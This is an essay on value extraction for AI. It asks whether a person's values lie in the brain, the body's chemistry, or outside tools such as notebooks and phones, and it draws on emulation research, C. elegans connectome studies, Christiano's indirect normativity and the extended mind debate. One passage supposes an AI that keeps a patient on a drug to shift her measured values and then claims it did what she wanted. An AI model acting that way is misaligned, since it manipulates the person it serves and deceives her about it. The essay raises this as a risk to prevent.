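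An AI therefore has good reason to measure some bodily variables and record which drugs a person takes, whether or not the body counts as part of the decision-making system. That choice matters once the AI can change the body. Suppose a Parkinson's patient gambles while taking a dopamine agonist and doesn't want to give up the drug. If the AI reads his present preferences from his brain and treats the drug as a fixed condition, it will renew the prescription and may even pay for his gambling. If it treats the dose as part of a state he has preferences about, it has to consider what he wanted before he took the drug and what he now wants from a medicine that also lets him walk.

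## How much body and environment does a simulated brain need?

Anyone simulating that patient's brain, or Ana's, would have to draw a boundary before running the simulation. If Ku's method worked from whole brain emulations, as Ku suggests it could, this would be an engineering choice about what to copy from Ana, what to replace with something generic and what to leave out. Ku's method also depends on how the model responds to all possible inputs, so the model would have to do more than behave like Ana on an ordinary day.

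*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it produces the right outputs by any means, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A model of Ana could fail in a similar way. If its builders fitted it only to afternoons when she had eaten lunch, it might pass every test on such afternoons and still mispredict what she does when hungry.

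### The 2008 roadmap

Most later work on emulation starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which proposed separate programs for the brain and its chemistry, the body, and the surroundings. The brain program sends signals to simulated muscles, and the body program sends back sensations and perhaps information about the body's state, such as its glucose level. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that accurate behaviour would require simulating the brain and some, but not all, of the body.

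The spinal cord is one part that Sandberg and Bostrom considered leaving out. It has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain, and stores some of what a person learns about standing and walking. An emulation with a generic cord instead of a copy of the person's own might need months to learn to use its body. They didn't think this would threaten anyone's identity, since people with spinal injuries remain the same people. The same seems true of values, which fits the finding that people with high spinal injuries do as well as others on the Iowa gambling task.

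Body chemistry is a harder case. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the body as supplying the brain with nutrients, hormones, salts and dissolved gases, most of which a person notices only when they cause something like hunger or thirst. They thought an emulation was "somewhat likely" to need this chemistry and very likely to need undiscovered neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals. Researchers already knew of more than 200 neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom considered all this manageable because the body's chemistry involves only about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer.

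How good the simulated body has to be depends on its purpose. The roadmap calls a body "adequate" if it gives the brain enough information of the right kind to function, and "convincing" if it feels nearly or exactly like the original. Early emulations would need only an adequate body. They would need models of nutrients and hormones only if someone wanted the emulation to respond realistically to hunger and eating, and simple models would be enough.

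That is sensible advice for an engineer who wants an emulation to talk and remember, but bad advice for someone trying to learn Ana's values, because hunger decides whether she buys the snack or donates. The roadmap counts an emulation of an individual as successful if its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's and it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. An emulated Ana who never got hungry could easily pass that test, because she would still know Ana's husband and remember Ana's childhood, but she would always donate the snack money.

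The computing power required to simulate a body isn't much of a reason to leave it out. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a full mechanical model of the muscles would take about a hundred trillion calculations per second, and a convincing environment several hundred trillion. They considered both small compared with what simulating the brain would require.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

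A simpler plan would be to copy only the brain's wiring. A connectome is a map of neurons and the connections between them. Neuroscientists have had one since 1986 for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. If wiring were enough to predict how a nervous system behaves, that should be easiest to show in this worm.

At a synapse, one neuron releases a chemical across a tiny gap to a particular neighbour. But neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a suitable receptor, including cells that share no synapse with the sender. A map of synapses doesn't show these signals.

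Monoamines, which include dopamine and serotonin, are one group of such chemicals. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, matched the worm's monoamine-releasing neurons with the neurons that have receptors for what they release. This gave 1,940 possible links, of which only 80 coincided with a synapse or a direct electrical connection. Of the 114 neurons with receptors for the monoamine tyramine, only seven received a synapse from a neuron that releases it. Bentley and colleagues note that monoamines signal conditions that matter to the whole animal, such as whether food is available. A copy of the wiring alone could therefore lose the worm's equivalent of the difference between Ana's afternoons.

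Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, form a much denser network than synapses do. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, combined data on which neurons make each peptide, which receptors it activates and where the cells lie. They didn't know how far peptides travel, so they drew one map in which peptides act only between neurons whose fibres run in the same bundle, and another in which they can act anywhere within the same region of the body. The first map contains 34% of all possible connections between neurons and the second 44%, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only 4 to 5% of the pairs linked by peptides also share a synapse. One type of neuron, CAN, has no chemical synapses but appears to exchange peptides with much of the nervous system.

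Both maps show which neurons could signal to each other, but not which ones do. To test this, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all the pairs in the worm's head, and 1,310 passed a strict test for a reliable response. They then compared the responses with the predictions of a model based on the connectome. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the model predicted the strength of each response less accurately than guessing the same average for every pair. Adjusting the strength of each wired connection to match the data improved the fit, but it was still poor.

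Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 worms with a mutation that blocks one of the main ways of releasing chemicals outside synapses. In 53 pairs, the second neuron reliably responded in normal worms and reliably failed to respond in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely through chemicals released outside synapses. Activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in normal worms in three types of neuron that the wiring model had predicted would not respond, but those responses were weak or absent in the mutants. Some of these signals took less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them all as a slow background influence.

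The wiring model fitted the mutants better than the normal worms, but still poorly. Missing chemical signals therefore explain only part of its failure, and wrong assumptions about timing or strength may explain some of the rest. The worms were also held still, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible had left them less active than usual. Randi and colleagues add that drifting chemicals may suit a very small animal, and that their speed and reach may be more limited in a mammal's brain. We can therefore infer little about Ana's percentages from the worm's.

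These experiments do show that two nervous systems with the same wiring can behave differently. That is a reason to copy more than the wiring, though not to copy the rest of the body, since the chemicals in the experiments came from neurons. However, a receptor responds to a molecule whatever its source. An emulation that includes Ana's receptors needs a level for each chemical that reaches them. Her gut and glands help to set some of those levels, so a builder who leaves out the gut still has to decide how it would have affected them.

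### Simulated animals with bodies

Researchers have started to put simulated nervous systems into simulated bodies. OpenWorm, a collaborative project begun in 2011, connects a model of a worm's neurons to a model of its muscles and the fluid around it. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm can move but receives no sensory feedback from its movements. The more recent BAAIWorm responds to its surroundings and reproduces the zigzag path of a real worm. Other groups have built simulated zebrafish larvae that respond to visual motion much as real larvae do.

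Models built from the fruit fly's connectome, the complete wiring diagram of its brain, have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. A wiring diagram may be good enough for some behaviours and misleading for others, and it isn't yet clear which.

Hunger is hard for these models to simulate. A real worm changes how it searches after its food is removed, and it may lie still for a long time after eating its fill. To reproduce this behavior, a model would need to track what the worm has eaten and let that change how its neurons respond. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that models still largely omit neuromodulation. They include hormones and neuropeptides among the signals that an emulation's simulated body and surroundings must supply.

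They leave open whether an emulation must include the whole body or can include only the brain, and they call the question of which variables are essential a "strictly empirical question". That seems right if the aim is to reproduce behaviour, because experimenters can change a hormone, see whether behaviour changes, and add the hormone to the model if it does. But they can't use such an experiment to determine which level of the hormone to use when they ask the emulation what it wants.

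### Christiano's specified person

A value extraction method could ask what somebody would conclude after thinking carefully, instead of reading values directly. Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is an approach of this kind.

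In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a definition mathematically precise. It describes a particular human in a hypothetical situation, with a very powerful computer to help them think, and lets the outcome of their thinking determine the AI's utility function. The definition is like a program that would print the answer if anyone could run it for long enough. The AI would reason about what the program would print without anyone having to run it, much as a mathematician can reason about a digit of π that nobody has calculated.

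Christiano believed this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

If Ana were the human, the definition would consist of a description of her and a description of her situation, and the programmer would choose where to divide the two. Everything in the description of Ana is part of what makes the decision, and she can look at, talk to or be affected by the rest. If the description of Ana is a brain emulation, her blood chemistry, her notebook and her husband are all part of her situation.

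Ku's method also puts these things outside the brain, but they still exist in its model of the world. In a definition like Christiano's, they exist only if the programmer writes them in. Ana might have a desk and a computer with unlimited computing power, but no husband, no charity writing to her and no lunch. This helpfully forces the programmer to be explicit, because a program can't run on a vague instruction to give Ana "normal" hormones. However, the programmer could still specify her cortisol level precisely and get it wrong.

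The choice matters more because Ana may have to think for a very long time. Critics have worried that people in such an ideal setting might change unpredictably, and a small error in her chemistry would have years to affect her conclusions. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulated human might need a convincing environment for long-term mental well-being. A body and a room adequate for a ten-minute test may therefore be inadequate for her deliberation.

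### The problem of the reference condition

The builders of any simulation of Ana have to set her hormone levels, how much she has slept recently and who, if anyone, is with her. The values they choose are the simulation's reference condition. They can't avoid choosing by leaving things out, because a hormone level of zero is a deficiency and a simulation with no surroundings is a form of sensory deprivation, which Sandberg and Bostrom say appears to impair people's thinking and perception within days.

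Scanning Ana's brain doesn't settle the matter either. The roadmap concentrates on methods that destroy the brain, either just after death or from frozen tissue, and says that scanning might lose the neuromodulators between cells. This would probably cause amnesia for the period just before the scan, a minor loss if the emulation otherwise worked. But the builders would then have to supply the missing neuromodulator levels themselves. Even a perfect scan might only record the levels in Ana's brain as she was dying.

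Ku's plan is to look at responses to all possible inputs, but if a hormone is a parameter rather than an input, the AI must still choose its level when it tests Ana. If the AI tests every level too, it learns what she would do when rested, drunk, feverish or close to death, but not which of those responses express her values.

The AI could use Ana's current condition for a choice that is over by the evening, but not for one that outlasts the condition. Suppose, with the same invented numbers as before, that Ana wants to set up a year's standing order for afternoons when she misses lunch and her energy level is 80. She must choose now whether the money goes to a snack or to charity, without knowing when she will be on her drug. She has taken it for eight of the past ten months.

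| Condition of the simulated Ana | Setpoint | Worth of snack | Worth of giving | Standing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the drug | 100 | 15 | 6 | Snack |
| On the drug | 90 | 5 | 6 | Donation |
| Average of the ten months | 92 | 9 | 6 | Snack |

**Her average condition.** The last row shows a simulation of Ana with a setpoint of 92, her average over the ten months. A snack adds 15 units and takes her from 80 to 95, which reduces her distance from the setpoint from 12 to 3, so the snack is worth 9. The simulated Ana orders the snack, although the real Ana would have donated in eight of the ten months and never had a setpoint of 92. Averages are reasonable for quantities that vary a little around a typical value, such as body temperature, but they work badly when a person alternates between distinct conditions. Some conditions, such as whether Ana's husband is with her in the evening,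 have no meaningful average.

Relying on the condition Ana would choose to be in respects her higher-order preferences. People often have firm views about when to trust themselves, and many would rather not make a big decision late at night. But the AI has to ask Ana while she is in some condition. If she wants the drug when she is off it and wants to stay on it once she has started, she ends up on it from either starting point, and the AI can order the donation. If she prefers whichever condition she is already in, the answer depends on when the AI asks. And if she wants the drug when she is hungry but wants to stop once she is on it, because she misses enjoying dinner, she will keep switching between the two.

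The AI also has to ask which condition Ana would want to be in when someone asks about her values. She might choose to be on the drug to lose weight without thinking that it makes her a better judge of how to spend money. Similarly, someone may choose to get drunk at a wedding but not want to be asked about their pension while drunk.

**Many conditions combined.** The AI could simulate Ana both on and off the drug and combine the results. It then needs a rule for combining them. If each month gets one vote, the donation wins by eight to two. If the AI averages the worth of the snack instead, it gets

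0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7

which is more than 6, so the snack wins. Averaging also assumes that a point of worth means the same on the drug as off it, and nothing in Ana's choices establishes that.

Ku's method is closest to this answer, because it merges the utility functions of Ana's possible continuations and tries to correct for the influence of their circumstances. But that correction requires choosing a baseline. To remove the drug's influence, the AI has to compare Ana on the drug with Ana off it and treat Ana off the drug as the baseline. That choice may seem obvious for a drug, but it is much less obvious for a hormone, since everyone has some level of it, or for the company of a husband she has lived with for decades.

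Her average condition is the weakest of the three answers, because it can describe someone who never existed. The condition she would choose is the best answer when every reasonable starting point leads to it, since the choice is then hers. When different starting points lead to different conditions, the AI can at least simulate several of them to see which decisions change, and leave those decisions, such as the standing order, to her.

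The weights given to different conditions also need protection from the AI. If they depend on how many months Ana will spend on the drug, an AI that can renew her prescription can also change what counts as her values. It could keep her on the drug until the donation won under either rule, then report that it was doing what she wanted. Basing the weights on her life before the AI influenced it would prevent this, but would also tie her to old habits she might have been trying to change.

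## Are notebooks and phones part of the mind that holds the values?

The builders of a simulated Ana would also have to decide whether to give her a copy of the notebook that lists her charitable pledges. If the notebook is part of her mind rather than her surroundings, leaving it out is more like removing some of her memories than leaving out the view from her window.

The extended mind thesis is that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. Most later work defends or attacks the argument in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998).

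### Tetris, Otto and the parity principle

The argument starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the mind takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to get it into position. They call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make thinking easier.

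Clark and Chalmers add an imaginary player from the future, whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of that player's thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it works outside the skull. They say that nobody can appeal to this difference without assuming the answer. Under their general rule, known as the parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head. Adam Toon explains in *Minds, materials and metaphors* that the principle is a rule of thumb for judging a process by what it does, regardless of where it happens.

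Someone could accept all this about a brief process like turning a shape and still hold that beliefs and desires are in the brain. Clark and Chalmers therefore turn to memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum in it and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

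Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative explanation that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, calling it "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted it. Otto uses his notebook for nearly everything, so the alternative would add a needless clause about the notebook to every explanation of what he does.

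They don't think that every notebook is part of somebody's mind. Otto's qualifies because of four features:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that a notebook entry counts as a belief only if the person consciously endorsed it in the past, since a person might pick up a belief subliminally or through tampering with their memory.

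Clark and Chalmers regard the remaining differences between Otto and Inga as shallow. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, just as a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read the notebook in the dark, but we don't say that Inga stops believing the address overnight because she can't recall it while she is asleep. Otto has to look at a page, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* also recalls information by seeing it displayed in front of him, and it still seems to come from his memory.

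Finally, they imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so goes there. If the two men have different beliefs before they open their notebooks, the difference can't be inside their skins, so at least one of their beliefs isn't wholly in the head.

### From an address to a pledge

Ana's notebook has all four features when it comes to her donations. She looks up the amounts and recipients whenever she pays, finds them easily, doesn't reconsider them, and wrote them down herself after deciding on them. The notebook would be a poor store of her political opinions, because she can answer questions about those without opening it.

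However, Otto's notebook holds a belief, while his desire to see the exhibition stays in his head. *The Extended Mind and the range of our mental states*, a 2013 conference paper, criticises defenders of the thesis for arguing almost entirely about beliefs, although they mean it to cover desires and fears as well. As a possible exception, Clark and Chalmers suggest that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a customer's beliefs about their favourite meals, and that this could even be a case of extended desire. Chalmers returned to the idea in his 2008 foreword to Clark's book *Supersizing the Mind* and thought it had some merit.

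The waiter is a doubtful example. Suppose Ana asks for "the usual" and he brings lentil soup. If she could have named the soup herself, he knows nothing about her tastes that she doesn't. If she couldn't, he knows something about her tastes that she has forgotten, but she might have gone off lentils since. The waiter holds her desire only if his memory helps make it true that she wants the soup, instead of just recording that she does.

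A pledge comes closer to this. Suppose Ana has a twin who is identical to her from the skin inwards. Each woman's notebook contains a pledge to give 5% of her income to charity, but Ana's lists a malaria charity and her twin's lists a food bank. Neither remembers the name of her charity, so on payday each looks it up in her notebook and pays it. The real Ana isn't this forgetful, and years of payments would leave some trace in her brain. But if the twins' brains did match, Ku's method would start from the same transition function and brain state for both. It would therefore find the same decision algorithm and utility function, even though the women support different charities.

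The boundary also matters more for values than for beliefs. Twin Otto is mistaken about where the museum is, so an AI that knows New York can take him to 53rd Street without deciding whether his false belief was in his head or on paper. Twin Ana hasn't made a mistake, because no map or directory could show that she should have pledged to the malaria charity instead. If an AI ignores her notebook, it can't find out which charity she chose by learning more about charities in general.

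Gertler points out in *The Narrow Mind* that Otto's and Twin Otto's brains match only while their notebooks are closed. Once Twin Otto reads his entry, he consciously thinks that the museum is on 51st Street, and this difference inside his head explains where he goes. If he misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would go there, as Otto does. Gertler concludes that the notebook affects what Otto does only by affecting his conscious thoughts. A method that read only the thoughts active in Ana's brain would therefore detect her support for the malaria charity on payday, but not that evening, after she had forgotten the name again.

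### A value, a reminder or a record?

The thought experiment doesn't show that the pledge is a value. The pledge might be a reminder of a value that is still in Ana's brain, or evidence of a decision she made. An AI could investigate by asking what would happen if somebody tore out the page.

Suppose Ana wants to save as many children's lives as she can, and after an hour of reading she would choose the malaria charity again for that reason. The entry is then a reminder that saves her an hour. The value it serves is in her brain, and a method that examines only her brain could find it.

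Now suppose she chose the charity after weeks of research that she could not repeat and has mostly forgotten. She trusts the entry because she trusts her earlier judgment. If she learned that the charity had invented its results, she would cross it out. The entry is evidence of what she judged best by her own standards when she had the facts in front of her, and like other evidence, it can mislead. An AI serving her should take the entry seriously, but it should also tell her about the invented results.

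The best case for a value stored in a notebook is a choice made without a deciding reason. Ana might have thought two charities were equally good, picked one, and written down a promise to stick with it. Her other values don't favour either charity, so if she forgot her choice, no amount of reading about the charities would help her recover it. If anything now commits her to one and not the other, it is the page. Someone who thinks all values are in the brain can still reply that Ana values keeping her promises, and that the page only records which promise she made.

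A written pledge could be a record of a decision, or the page itself could hold the value. Most real pledges are probably a mixture, but people tend to revise them when they learn something new about the recipient, which fits the first idea better.

Philosophers who apply the extended mind thesis to emotions might say this looks for the value in the wrong place. Critics have objected that a notebook can prompt a longing but can't feel one, so desires and emotions stay inside the body even if beliefs don't. Defenders answer that the notebook doesn't have to feel anything, because the parity principle applies to the person and the object together. In one of their examples, a woman records her parents' slights in a diary and rereads it. Without the diary she might let the matter drop, but with it she regularly gets angry. They say the diary is part of her lasting resentment. Similarly, Ana and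 her notebook together might be committed to the malaria charity, although neither her brain nor the notebook would be on its own.

The diary plausibly keeps the woman's resentment going. It is harder to say whether the diary is part of the resentment, since a friend who kept bringing up the slights would have the same effect. An AI that treated the resentment as one of her values might make sure she never lost the diary, even though she would be happier without it.

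*The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses*, by Alfano and Skorburg, offers a test for when something outside a person is part of a character trait, such as honesty, and when the trait merely depends on it. Following Orestis Palermos, they look for a feedback loop, in which the states of each system regularly set parameters of the other. The Sun and a plant don't form a loop, because the Sun affects how fast the plant grows but the plant has practically no effect on the Sun. When the influence goes mostly one way, Alfano and Skorburg think the trait is probably embedded in its surroundings instead of extended into them.

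By this test, Ana's notebook is arguably part of her generosity if she records every payment, writes down how she felt about it, and adjusts the next month's amount in response. The case is much weaker for a pledge she wrote once and never touched again, because she no longer affects it. This result is awkward for value extraction, since a commitment she never revises may be one of her firmest. The notebook also gives her information, so for value extraction it looks more like an input than a parameter.

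### Coupling and constitution

The best-known objection to the extended mind is that it confuses coupling with constitution. Two things are coupled if they interact, but one partly constitutes the other only if it is a component of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make fun of Clark by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and having him answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. Their serious example is that the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely coupled to the muscle but aren't part of it. Likewise, Ana could constantly use and trust her notebook without it being part of her mind.

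This objection would be decisive if Clark and Chalmers argued only from how often Otto uses his notebook. But they also rely on the role its entries play, and so on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does, not what it is made of. Gertler sets out their argument as follows. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same role in explaining his actions as the stored beliefs in his brain. Those stored beliefs are mental states, and anything that plays the same role as one of a person's mental states is itself one of that person's mental states. So the entries are among Otto's mental states. Since the argument is valid, a critic has to reject one of its premises, and accusing Clark and Chalmers of confusing coupling with constitution doesn't do that.

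Adams and Aizawa go further. They say we need a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they propose that cognitive processes must involve content that is not derived. The word "malaria" on Ana's page has derived content, because it means what it does by a convention among English speakers. Her thought about malaria, they believe, gets its meaning in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. The shapes on a Tetris screen also lack underived content, because they are the blocks to be turned rather than representations of them.

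Clark replies that people sometimes think by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets. The meaning of the overlap is a convention, yet the picturing is surely part of thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains what circles on paper mean, but not how a mental image of those circles gets its meaning. Nobody could picture a car before someone had invented cars, but that doesn't make the meaning of the picture a convention. They add that a community can agree on what a flag means because everyone can see it, whereas people can't agree on what a pattern of neurons means because they can't pick out the right pattern.

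Adams and Aizawa admit that they don't know how much of a cognitive state must have non-derived content. This leaves Clark room to argue that Otto and his notebook together meet this condition, because Otto's brain contains plenty of such content. Their other condition concerns the kind of processing. Human memory and perception obey psychological laws that a notebook doesn't. Clark answers that a more general science of storing and retrieving information might cover both. Adams and Aizawa say that this is possible but that the evidence is against it, since brains and devices such as DVD players process information in very different ways. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they call their position "contingent intracranialism", which allows that a mind could extend into its tools but holds that human minds don't. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution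 Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both this objection and the one about coupling.

Their mark of the cognitive would exclude Ana's notebook, but this matters less for value extraction than for psychology. Psychologists want to group together processes that obey the same laws, and a notebook may well not belong in that group. An AI extracting values has to find out what Ana is committed to. A written pledge might settle that, just as a signed contract can settle what she owes even though the paper doesn't think. The objection leaves open whether an AI should look in the notebook, but it makes it harder to justify looking there on the grounds that the notebook is part of her mind.

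### Rupert's embedded alternative

Robert Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) contrasts the view that thinking literally extends into the environment with the view that it is embedded there. On the embedded view, thinking may depend very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on objects outside the body, but those objects aren't themselves mental. Otto's notebook would be a scaffold, an outside support that helps a person think or act without being part of the person's mind. As Alfano and Skorburg explain, Rupert thinks the embedded view can account for the same cases. If so, he says, we should prefer it because it requires a smaller change to what we already believe.

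Clark and Chalmers think their view gives simpler explanations because it removes the extra step about the notebook. But if Ana pays the wrong charity because coffee has smudged the page, an explanation has to mention the page. If a memory disorder caused the same mistake, an explanation would likewise have to mention the disorder, so the smudge alone doesn't show that the page is outside her mind.

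Rupert also argues that notebooks and human memory differ too much to belong to the same kind. People remember things better when they make the connections themselves than when they only read them. Learning a new association can also interfere with an old one, so someone who has just learned a friend's new phone number may find it harder to recall the previous one. A notebook shows neither effect, so Ana's old entries don't fade when she adds another charity.

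A defender of the extended mind can reply that these are peculiarities of human memory, not requirements for having beliefs. If a surgeon cured Inga of interference, she would still believe that the museum is on 53rd Street. That seems right, but it means that the role of a belief must leave out many details of how human memory works, and the more it leaves out, the more things outside the body can play it.

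### How much would the parity principle let in?

Functionalists have long wanted to allow for minds very different from human ones, such as a Martian that might believe things and feel pain without having neurons. Daniel Weiskopf's *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries*, which first appeared in 2008, points out that functionalists already accept beliefs and desires made of silicon, or of silicon and neurons together. He sees nothing in functionalism that requires the material to be inside the body, and in that sense the extended mind isn't a radical idea.

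Mark Sprevak thinks the idea is more radical than Clark and Chalmers realised. *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013), a blog post about these arguments, describes his example of an alien that stores its memories as ink marks inside its head. If the ink marks can be the alien's memories, the parity principle implies that marks in a diary can be a person's memories too. For Sprevak's purpose the alien only has to be possible, because functionalism is supposed to be an account of what would count as a mind. It therefore doesn't matter if such an alien is unlikely to evolve, as the post's title suggests.

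The argument becomes more troubling if the alien has ink marks it has never used. Some animals are born with fears and preferences that they may never act on, so an alien might hatch with many of these stored in ink. Suppose someone hands Ana a leaflet asking for donations to a donkey sanctuary, and she puts it in her bag unread. If the alien can have an unread preference for helping donkeys, the parity principle seems to imply that Ana can too. Sprevak takes such results as a reason to doubt functionalism, not as a discovery about what people believe and want.

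Clark and Chalmers could exclude the leaflet using their four features, since Ana has never consulted or endorsed it. But the alien has never consulted or endorsed its inborn library either, and the principle rules out stricter standards for things outside the head. Rupert raises a related problem with requiring past endorsement. If Clark and Chalmers drop the requirement, anyone who trusts a telephone directory might already believe every number in it. If they keep it, the mind extends only to entries the person has consciously endorsed, so its extension depends on a process inside the person.

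Some functionalists try to block the argument at an earlier step. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*, a reply to Sprevak, distinguishes a theory of mental states in general from a theory of human belief. Human beliefs might need particular connections with consciousness and deliberate judgment, while Martians could have different states with their own connections to each other. A human notebook might lack the connections needed for either kind of state. In *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Wadham also argues that the everyday functionalism Clark relies on does not imply that minds extend, and criticises Sprevak's argument.

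Weiskopf suggests that the notebook lacks the connections that beliefs have to one another. When a person learns something, their other beliefs usually adjust without deliberate effort. If Ana hears at breakfast that her malaria charity has closed, she immediately stops expecting its newsletter, but the entry in her notebook stays as it was. If that entry is one of her standing commitments, she is still committed to paying a charity that she knows no longer exists. Human memory sometimes fails to adjust too, as when people automatically drive towards a house they moved out of last month. But such lapses are exceptions, whereas a notebook never adjusts by itself. This seems to be the strongest reason to think that the entry and a stored belief play different roles.

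Gertler accepts that the notebook entry is as much a part of Otto's mind as his stored beliefs are, but concludes that neither is part of it in the fullest sense. In her view, only conscious thoughts, sensations and desires are straightforwardly mental, and stored ones count only because they can become conscious or shape conscious thought. One of her reasons is the case of Elsa, who has willingly given control of her thoughts to a demon that she wrongly believes is virtuous. The demon has the same four features as Otto's notebook: it is always present, its thoughts reach her without effort, she can't help accepting them, and she agreed to the arrangement in advance. Yet when Elsa later wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, she surely means something like the demon. A value extraction method that tested for these four features would treat the demon's promptings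 as coming from Elsa herself.

In another of Gertler's cases, Otto shares a notebook with his twin brother, Ingo. Each brother trusts every entry, and neither can tell who wrote which. If the notebook is part of both their minds, each holds the other's beliefs. If Ana and her husband recorded their pledges this way, an AI could not tell from the notebook who had made which pledge.

Gertler's own boundary would be hard to use for value extraction. Most of what Ana cares about is not in her conscious mind at any given moment, and none of it is during dreamless sleep. A method that used only her conscious desires would have very little to work with, so it would have to include stored ones, as Gertler's looser sense of "mental" allows. But once the method includes stored desires, Gertler's argument gives no reason to count only those stored in the brain.

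Clark and Chalmers have continued to defend the thesis. Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022) applies it to smartphones and augmented reality. Clark's *The Experience Machine* (2023) connects it to the theory that brains constantly predict what they will sense next. On this theory, the brain selects actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty, and checking a phone can do this as well as searching memory can. Clark's account may explain why Ana reaches for her notebook to find the name of a charity, but it doesn't explain why she is committed to paying that charity, because she could reduce her uncertainty just as well by reading about a charity she dislikes.

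In work since 2020, Toon suggests that defenders of the extended mind should treat talk of mental states as a useful fiction. We describe Inga as if she had something like notes inside her head, though we don't expect to find any there. Describing Otto as believing what is in his notebook can be just as useful, and we needn't ask where the belief really is. If the same goes for preferences, an AI that searches Ana's brain for a stored preference may be looking for something that was never there. It could still ask which description of her is most useful for serving her, but it would need a standard for judging descriptions, and treating preferences as a useful fiction doesn't provide one.

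### Which parts of a phone would count?

A phone can do everything that Otto's notebook does, and many people have one with them nearly all the time. Clark and Chalmers wrote before smartphones, but they thought certain files on a person's computer might count as part of the mind, while the internet as a whole probably would not. The same distinction applies within Ana's phone. If she moves her list of pledges from the notebook to a notes app and uses it the same way, the case for counting it as part of her mind is as strong as it was for the notebook.

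Ana's phone also contains material she never chose, including adverts, default settings and a donation app that her employer installed. If the app suggests a charity each December and she donates without thinking, it has the first three features, at least for December donations, and lacks only past endorsement. Clark and Chalmers were most willing to drop that requirement, but there is good reason to keep it when an AI is used to learn Ana's values. Without it, anyone who could get a default onto her phone could add to what the AI treated as her values.

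If she sets up a monthly payment in her banking app, the app sends the money whether or not she thinks about it. The instruction affects where her money goes more directly than a notebook entry does, but she no longer retrieves it or endorses it again. It is more like a letter she has already posted than a memory. An AI could take it as good evidence of what she wanted on the day she set it up, and weaker evidence of what she wants several years later.

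### Can a brain-only method recover the pledge?

Rupert's view suggests how a method could place the boundary at Ana's brain without losing her pledge. It would treat the notebook as an input. Ku's method considers how a brain would respond to every possible input, which includes every possible notebook entry. It would find that Ana pays whichever charity the page lists. Let c be the charity that receives the money and n the charity on the page. In a simplified version, using the invented value of 6 for a donation, the utility function for both Ana and her twin could be

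U(c, n) = 6 if c = n, and 0 otherwise

Ku's causal model of the world contains the notebooks, so the AI can look up n for each woman. It then sends Ana's money to the malaria charity and her twin's to the food bank. The twins have the same utility function, but the best action for each is different because their circumstances differ. Ku's theory of meaning already allows for this, since a thought like "the charity I chose" can refer to different charities for two people with identical brains.

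So a brain-only method gives the twins the same values, but an AI using it can still treat them differently. This makes the argument from twins matter much less in practice. However, the AI can treat them differently only if the method includes the notebook in its model of the world. A simulation that put Ana in an empty room without her notebook would show that she wants to pay the charity written in it, but not which charity that is.

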